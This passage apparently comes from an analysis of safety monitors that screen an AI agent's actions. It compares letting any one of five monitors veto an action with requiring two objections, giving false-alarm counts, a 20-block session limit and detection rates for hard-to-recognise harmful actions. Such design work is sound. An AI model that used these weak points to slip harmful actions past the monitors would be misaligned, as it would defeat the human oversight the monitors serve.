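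With the shared cause, going from three vetoes to five stops another 0.2% of harmful actions and blocks another 0.8% of harmless ones. Since harmless actions are far more common, nearly all of the extra blocks would be mistakes. If ten of every 10,000 checked actions are harmful, five monitors with vetoes block about 198 harmless actions to stop nine or ten harmful ones. A person who reviewed those blocks would soon get used to overruling them.

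In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads only to a retry, but it counts towards the session limit of 20 blocked actions. A monitor that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions reaches that limit after about 5,000 checked actions, and one that wrongly blocks 2% reaches it after about 1,000.

Requiring two of the five monitors to object avoids almost all of these false alarms, and the number of harmful actions let through barely rises in the last column. The drop in false alarms depends on their being independent, because a harmless command that looks suspicious to every monitor would still be blocked. The two-objection rule does much worse on harmful actions that are hard to recognise. If each monitor has only a 20% chance of recognising a particular harmful action, letting any one of the five veto it stops it 67% of the time, while requiring two objections stops it 26% of the time.
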